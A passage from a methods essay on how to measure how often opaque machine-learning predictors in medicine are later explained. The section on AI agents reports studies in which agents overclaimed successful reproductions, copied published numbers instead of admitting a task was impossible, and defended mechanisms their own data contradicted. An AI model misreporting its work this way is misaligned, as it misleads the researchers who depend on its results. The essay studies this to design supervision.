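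How a correction appears may also matter. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) found in three experiments that people's belief in a refuted finding fell more when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original researchers accepted it. The enzyme correction appeared in a different journal, so it lacked at least the first advantage.

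### Three claims about attention

Dramatic artifacts are probably over-represented among the examples people repeat. The best evidence is the tank and wolf stories. The tank story has no known predictor behind it, and researchers planted the flaw in the wolf story, but people retell both as accidents. Two stories can't show how skewed the whole set of examples is, which would take a count of the artifacts mentioned in textbooks, talks and news articles. The citation studies add little, because their results conflict on whether failed findings get more attention and none of them measured how dramatic the findings were.

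Partial lists of ordinary artifacts provide better evidence, and they suggest that such artifacts are under-represented. The leakage survey is by far the longest list, and the insect bubbles and discussion-group headers are the same kind of mundane error. Others presumably remain undiscovered because nobody looks for them. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* covers 89 highly cited studies, only 24 of which had a replication that met its criteria. If most of these famous medical findings lack a suitable replication, an obscure predictor probably lacks one too.

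It is harder to show that the press covers mysterious predictors when they are announced but does not cover later failures to explain them. The discovery that networks can recognize race from X-rays drew press coverage, but nobody seems to have compared coverage of such announcements with coverage of later failures to explain the predictors. The closest evidence is the small share of citations that mention a failed replication. A team that studies a network for a year and still can't say what it uses would presumably get even less attention, because its result, unlike a failed replication, contradicts no earlier claim. Specialists are a partial exception, because they have a reason to mention that a question is still open when they propose to work on it, as Glocker and colleagues did for race in X-rays.

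All three claims can be true at once. In the invented field of 120 predictors, suppose that 3 of the 33 artifacts make dramatic stories. If people remember all 3 of those and a tenth of the other cases, they remember about 15 cases, including 3 ordinary artifacts. Dramatic artifacts then make up 20% of what they remember, compared with 2.5% of the field, while ordinary ones make up 20% instead of 25%. Together, artifacts look too common, at 40% instead of 28%. But if people forgot every ordinary artifact and remembered only the dramatic ones, artifacts would make up about 26% of what they remember, slightly below the true share.

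In the same field, people might remember the announcements of some of the 26 unexplained predictors without ever hearing that anyone had tried to explain them. They would then think nobody had tried, when people had tried and failed.

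## What a sound base rate would require

A sound base rate requires a list of predictors fixed in advance (a sampling frame) and an outcome for every predictor on the list or for a random sample of them. Researchers in neighboring fields have already tried most parts of such a study.

### Where the list could come from

A study registry is the obvious source, and White and colleagues used one to list their 928 clinical prediction studies. They then had to go through 697 papers linked to the records to find the 152 that reported the planned model. Researchers had already finished 74 of the 928 studies when they registered them, so they could have known the results. A registry would also probably miss most opaque predictors, because a team that trains a network on old retinal photographs has little reason to register anything.

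Ethics committees approve many studies that nobody registers. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* (Schmucker, Schell and colleagues, 2014) combined 17 projects that followed studies from committee approval onward. Studies with statistically significant results had 2.8 times the odds of publication, a figure that nobody could calculate from published papers alone. Committee records are of limited use for opaque predictors because committees rarely open their files to outsiders and work on public datasets often needs no approval.

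The easiest list to make is all the papers in chosen journals and years. The resulting rate would apply only to published predictors, which suits a reader deciding whether to believe a new paper, but not someone interested in all the models people train.

A systematic sweep avoids part of this problem. In a sweep, a team tries to predict many things from one kind of data and reports every result, including the failures. Journals can still choose which sweeps to publish, and teams presumably run them where they expect to find something.

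### Two sweeps that included weak results

Rim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of systemic biomarkers from retinal photographs*, trained 47 networks to predict 47 bodily measures, including blood pressure, muscle mass and markers of thyroid function. They used 236,257 photographs from seven groups of people in Asia and Europe. For 37 of the 47 measures, R² (the share of the variation between people that a model's predictions account for) was no higher than 0.14 in any outside test set. If the ten successes had appeared in ten separate papers, readers would not have known about the other 37 attempts.

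The ten successes are less solid than they sound, because a measure had to pass 0.14 in only one outside group to be left off the list of failures. The table gives the results for four of the measures.

| Measure | R² on internal test data | R² on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle mass | 0.52 | 0.33 (one group only) |
| Height | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Creatinine, a waste product in the blood | 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
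| Body weight | 0.36 | 0.04 to 0.19 |

If a measure had to pass 0.14 in every outside group, height, creatinine and weight would all drop out, leaving at most seven successes.

These may not be separate discoveries, because a network that recognizes sex can seem to detect height as well as smoking. Suppose men average 13 cm taller than women and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 6.5 cm. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, sex alone predicts height with an R² of 0.5, which is more than the network achieved. The same may be true of muscle mass.

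A sweep shows which predictors work, but someone still has to explain them, and the team may prefer to build something new. According to the review *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, the investigators went on to train RetiCAC, which estimates from a retinal photograph whether a person has calcium in the arteries of the heart. That work led to Reti-CVD, a cardiovascular risk score. Reti-CVD also learns from the whole photograph instead of from measured vessels, so it is another predictor to explain.

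In November 2026, Chen, Verma and colleagues published a much larger study, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, using 1.3 million slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex, age group and self-reported race from tissue of 25 organs, leaving out sex for six organs such as the prostate and breast. That made 69 tasks, and they reported the results of all of them.

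| Target | Average AUROC | Best organ | Worst organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | Stomach, 0.970 | Pancreas, 0.594 |
| Age group | 0.733 | Breast, 0.882 | Pancreas, 0.545 |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | Skin, 0.793 | Pancreas, 0.526 |

Chen and colleagues also scored every network at the end of training rather than at its best point, which removed one opportunity for selection. Differences in disease don't seem to account for most of the signal, since the average AUROC fell by about 0.01 to 0.02 when they compared only patients with similar diagnoses. They grouped diagnoses by the wording of the reports, which is fairly crude. All the slides came from one health system that stains and scans them centrally. This rules out some artifacts, but nobody knows yet whether the networks would work elsewhere.

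Chen and colleagues used a language model to search the literature for possible explanations of three strong results. For the prediction of race from skin, the candidates include pigment in the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, and differences in which patients doctors choose to biopsy. An earlier study by the same group had traced part of that signal to the epidermis. But Chen and colleagues present all the explanations as hypotheses, so none of the 69 predictors has an outcome yet. The 69 are a good starting list because nobody could have chosen them based on their outcomes.

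The 69 tasks are worth far fewer than 69 independent cases, however. Biologists described sex differences in the nuclei of neurons and white blood cells more than 70 years ago. If the networks rely on something similar in every organ, a single discovery could explain all 19 sex tasks at once. When $N$ cases fall into groups of $m$ and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information is

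$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 69 cases fall into three groups of 23, and cases within a group have a correlation of 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), they provide about as much information as six independent cases. A good list would therefore draw on sweeps from several unrelated fields and include a random sample of published predictors as a separate group.

### Which predictors to include

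The entry rule should state a minimum accuracy on a task that experts cannot do. The level chosen can determine which subjects the study covers. A minimum AUROC of 0.80 would exclude all 25 race tasks in the tissue slides, because the highest score among them was 0.793. Researchers should also test a few experts to check that they can't do the task, as Delavari and colleagues did with ophthalmologists.

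A predictor should also beat a simple baseline, or the list will fill up with networks that predict other traits only by recognizing age and sex. *Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye*, another sweep, compares each network with a model that uses facts such as age, sex, race and years with diabetes. The networks beat this baseline for seven measures on patients similar to those in the training data. On two groups of patients who differed substantially from those, they beat it only for low hemoglobin and a high level of the protein albumin in urine.

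It seems better to admit predictors on the evidence in their first paper and treat the test on outside data as part of the follow-up. Requiring success on that test for entry would exclude from the denominator most of the predictors that do not hold up.

Whoever makes the list should read only that first paper, then publish the list with a date before searching for follow-up work. Otherwise, knowing about a famous explanation or a retraction could influence borderline decisions.

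### Coding the outcomes

The coding rules need numerical thresholds so that coders do not have to decide case by case how much explanation is enough. Those below are illustrative. "Advantage" means how far the model's accuracy exceeds the baseline.

| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Explained | The case passes the four-part test for explanations given earlier, and the named features account for at least half of the advantage |
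| Artifact | Someone has named a flaw in how people collected or processed the data, and correcting it removes at least half of the advantage |
| Does not hold up | At least half of the advantage disappears on reanalysis or new data, and nobody has named a specific flaw |
| Unexplained after effort | The advantage survives on new data, no explanation passes, and people have spent at least two person-years looking |

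A case that fits none of these is still pending. Coders should judge the predictor's accuracy, not the paper's headline, because the choice between the two could by itself move the aftershock network from "explained" to "does not hold up". They should also record each cause's share of the advantage so that others can apply a stricter rule later. The best-known cases are useful for practice but don't belong in the sample, because the people writing the rules already know how those cases turned out.

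Two people should code every case without seeing each other's answers, because even simple categories cause disagreement. When White and colleagues went back over a random sample of 180 registry records, they disagreed about at least 11, mostly because researchers had described validation in nonstandard terms. Deciding whether a retinal network counts as explained is surely harder.

Raw agreement makes coders look better than they are, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

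$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of cases, and both assign the four outcomes in the same proportions as in the invented field of 120 predictors, chance agreement is 27% and kappa is 0.73. The study should publish both sets of codes, because a base rate that changes from 35% to 50% depending on the coder is a poor measurement.

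### Following up the silent cases

Suppose a study of those 120 predictors finds reported outcomes for 60, of which 30 were explained, 15 were artifacts, 10 did not hold up and 5 remain unexplained. The other 60 have no reported outcome. If none of them are explainable, the explained share is 30 of 120, or 25%. If all of them are, it is 90 of 120, or 75%. The gap between these bounds equals the share of predictors with no reported outcome, so narrowing it requires either finding some of the missing outcomes or making an assumption about them.

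A random sample of the silent cases is far more informative. Suppose researchers draw 20 of the 60 silent cases at random and follow them up, so that each sampled case represents three.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Already reported | Found in the 20 | Scaled to 60 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 30 | 4 | 12 | 42 (35%) |
| Artifact | 15 | 6 | 18 | 33 (28%) |
| Does not hold up | 10 | 3 | 9 | 19 (16%) |
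| Unexplained after effort | 5 | 7 | 21 | 26 (22%) |

Counting only the reported cases, the explained share is 50%. The correction is even larger for predictors that had found something real, where the share is 86% (30 of 35) among reported cases, instead of the 62% calculated earlier.

The margin of error comes entirely from the silent half, because the study already knows the outcomes of the reported cases. The explained share in the sample is 4 of 20, or 0.2, so

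$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \frac{60}{120} \times \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{20}} \times \sqrt{\frac{60-20}{60-1}} \approx 0.07$$

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval. The fraction 60/120 scales the error because only half of the predictors are uncertain. The first square root is the standard error of a share estimated from 20 cases, and the last one reduces that error because the researchers have examined a third of the silent cases. The explained share is therefore 35%, give or take about 7 percentage points.

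This formula assumes that the possible results follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation when the sample contains only four explained cases. An exact calculation finds the range of explained cases among the 60 that would not make a result of 4 in 20 too unlikely, and it gives an interval from 29% to 44%. For the unexplained share, the bell-curve approximation gives 22%, with a margin of about 9 points. Following up 40 silent cases instead of 20 would halve the margins.

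The sample has to stay random. If the researchers replaced a difficult case with one whose original team shares its code, they would bring back the bias they were trying to remove. Some cases may be impossible to settle because nobody kept the model or the data. If that happened to 5 of the 20, they would represent 15 of the 120 predictors, and each outcome's share would again have upper and lower bounds, 12.5 percentage points apart. This could easily happen, since only about 7% of the studies that White and colleagues examined planned to share data on individual participants.

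Asking the original teams for unpublished results is a good first step, but if nobody has tried to explain a model, the researchers estimating the base rate have to try themselves.

### Unfinished cases

Some cases will still be open when the money runs out. A cumulative incidence curve, the method that White and colleagues used for recently registered studies, estimates the share of cases that have reached an outcome by a given time while allowing for cases that people stopped following early. For explanations it makes sense to measure time in person-years of work. The share that has reached outcome $k$ by time $t$ is

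$$I_k(t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} S(t_{i-1}) \, \frac{d_{k,i}}{n_i}$$

At each time $t_i$, $n_i$ is the number of cases still under investigation, $d_{k,i}$ is the number that reach outcome $k$, and $S(t_{i-1})$ is the estimated share that had no outcome before then.

As a separate invented example, suppose that a team starts on 20 predictors. After one person-year on each, it has explained 3, found artifacts in 5, and has 12 open. It then drops 4 of the 12 because an employee leaves. After a second person-year on each of the other 8, it has explained 2 more and found 2 more artifacts. The explained share after two person-years is

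$$\frac{3}{20} + \frac{12}{20} \times \frac{2}{8} = 30\%$$

and the share still unexplained is 12/20 × 4/8, also 30%. Counting the 4 dropped cases as unexplained would give 40%, and leaving them out of the study would give 25%.

The calculation assumes that the dropped cases would have turned out like the others. That is reasonable if the team dropped them because an employee left, but not if it dropped them because they looked hopeless, so the log should record why work stopped on each case.

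The log should record how much work went into each unexplained predictor, as in "unexplained after two person-years," because the unexplained share can only fall as people put in more work. A predictor that someone examined for a weekend and one that several laboratories failed to explain could both be called unexplained, and a field could have a high unexplained share simply because nobody had tried very hard. The log should also list the features that people ruled out and the tools they used, since a person-year of work with AI agents in 2026 probably covers much more than a person-year did in 2019.

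### Cost, and what AI agents can do

Following up 20 silent cases by hand would be expensive, mostly because of the predictors that nobody can explain. Suppose each explained case and each artifact takes half a person-year, each predictor that does not hold up takes three months, and each unexplained one takes the full two years. The sample above would need about 20 person-years, 14 of them on the seven unexplained predictors. At $150,000 a year, that is about $3 million.

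AI agents that write and run code could do part of this work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), agents received the data and code behind 54 papers. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 machine-learning papers and fixed the target result, success criterion and computing budget for each paper in advance. In UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), agents had to rebuild experiments with specialist software in 93 tasks, in fields from chemistry to robotics.

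| Test | What the agents received | Best agent's full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Data and code that people had already checked | 78% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Code and data, but no trained model | 27% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Data but no code | 15% of papers |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Paper, instructions and scientific software | 14% of tasks |

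The rows are not directly comparable. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so their figures probably understate what the best agents could do. *PAPERBENCHX* included some of the strongest models but counts a task as a success only if the agent earns more than 90% of the available credit. Still, agents clearly do much better when given working code, which obscure predictors often lack.

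Computing is cheap compared with experts' time. An attempt cost Salunkhe and colleagues $12.21 on average, so one attempt at each of 120 predictors would cost about $1,500. For *PAPERBENCHX*, experts spent about ten hours preparing and checking each task. At that rate, 120 predictors would take 1,200 hours, or roughly eight months of one person's work. The computing and expert time together are a small fraction of the 20 person-years, but they would show only whether the reported accuracy can be reproduced.

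Finding out what a network uses is closer to original research, where the evidence is less encouraging. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day test in which an agent worked on the same open problems as two human teams. The agent did a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made substantive progress. Stronger models have come out since. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) also cites a finding that research agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict. An agent that did this with a retinal network would produce a convincing explanation of the wrong feature.

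Agents also need supervision when they report results. Those tested by Salunkhe and colleagues claimed 128 successes, but a separate model that examined the logs confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10, while another claimed 19 and had 27, so no single discount would correct the claims. Three people who graded the attempts without seeing the model's scores largely agreed with it.

An agent may also copy the published answer if it can see it. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Without the paper, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, correctly reported every time that it could not do them. With the paper, it did so only 63% of the time and tended to return the published number in the other cases. In a base-rate study, an agent should therefore not see the accuracy it is trying to reproduce.

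A failed attempt to check a result often provides no evidence about the predictor. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 results in 36 accepted papers. Of its 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 required nothing from the papers' authors, who may, for example, have declared in advance that some data were private or that the full experiment would take too long. Counting those as results that do not hold up would be a serious mistake. O'Connell's *ClaroAI-Bench*, a test built from 35 biomedical papers, scores access to the data and code separately from reproducibility, and a base-rate study could do the same.

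Agents and people could divide the work. Suppose an agent examines all 60 silent predictors and calls 18 of them explained, or 30%. People then examine a random 20. The agent called 6 of these explained, but people agree on only 4 and find no others. The agent's figure is 10 points too high in this sample, and subtracting that from 30% gives an estimate of 20% for all the silent predictors, the same as before. But the margin for the whole field falls from about 7 points to about 5, because the sample is now needed only to estimate the effect of the agent's mistakes. This works even with a mediocre agent, as long as people choose their 20 cases at random and don't look at its answers first.

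### Publishing the failures

A study like this would be easier if people published failed explanations. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be sensible because finding a record of someone else's failure took longer than trying again. Language models can now search such records quickly, so that reason no longer holds.

Lee also distinguishes failures caused by a flawed method, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. The distinction is useful for opaque predictors because other researchers can narrow their search if a careful test shows that a network doesn't need a certain feature, but they learn nothing from a test with a saliency map that ignores the network's weights. Lee has not tested the proposal and leaves open why busy researchers would write up their failures.

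In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and to publish logbooks that included their failures. It offered $500 in computing credits for the best negative result. Its scoring rules gave as many points for showing that a claim was false as for fully reproducing it (Hugging Face, 2026).

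Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers, and 23% of the papers had at least one claim that somebody disputed or judged false. These figures are not base rates, because participants chose which papers to attempt. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the refutations were wrong. Dong and colleagues mention one reproduction that had compared running times in different units. Rewards get people to report failures, but someone still has to check whether the paper or the reproduction was wrong.

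### Objections

One objection is that opaque predictors are too varied for a single rate to mean anything. There is good evidence that such averages can mislead. Schmucker and colleagues combined 22 projects that followed studies from trial registries to publication. On average, 54% of the studies were published, with a confidence interval of 42% to 66%. But the prediction interval for a new project of the same kind was 13% to 90%, so the average was nearly useless for predicting the next project's result, even though it was reasonably certain.

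The same could happen with predictors. If people can explain 70% of the models that use named measurements and 20% of those that use images, a list with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 45%, which is far from both. So the study should report separate rates for different kinds of data. These rates would be less precise because each group has fewer cases. A group of only 20 cases with an explained share of 35% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The objection is right about a single rate for all of science, but it also depends on how much the rates differ between fields, which nobody can measure without a list of cases for each field.

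One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that people can never work out what an opaque predictor has found. It doesn't show that they could do it for the next predictor, whose inputs may not already have names, as the knot network's did. A base rate is therefore still needed.

A failure, however well documented, is much less conclusive than a success, because a predictor that is unexplained after two person-years may be explained in the third. Even if researchers tried to explain 20 predictors drawn at random from a very large field and explained none of them, the true share that people could explain with the same effort might still be as high as 14%.
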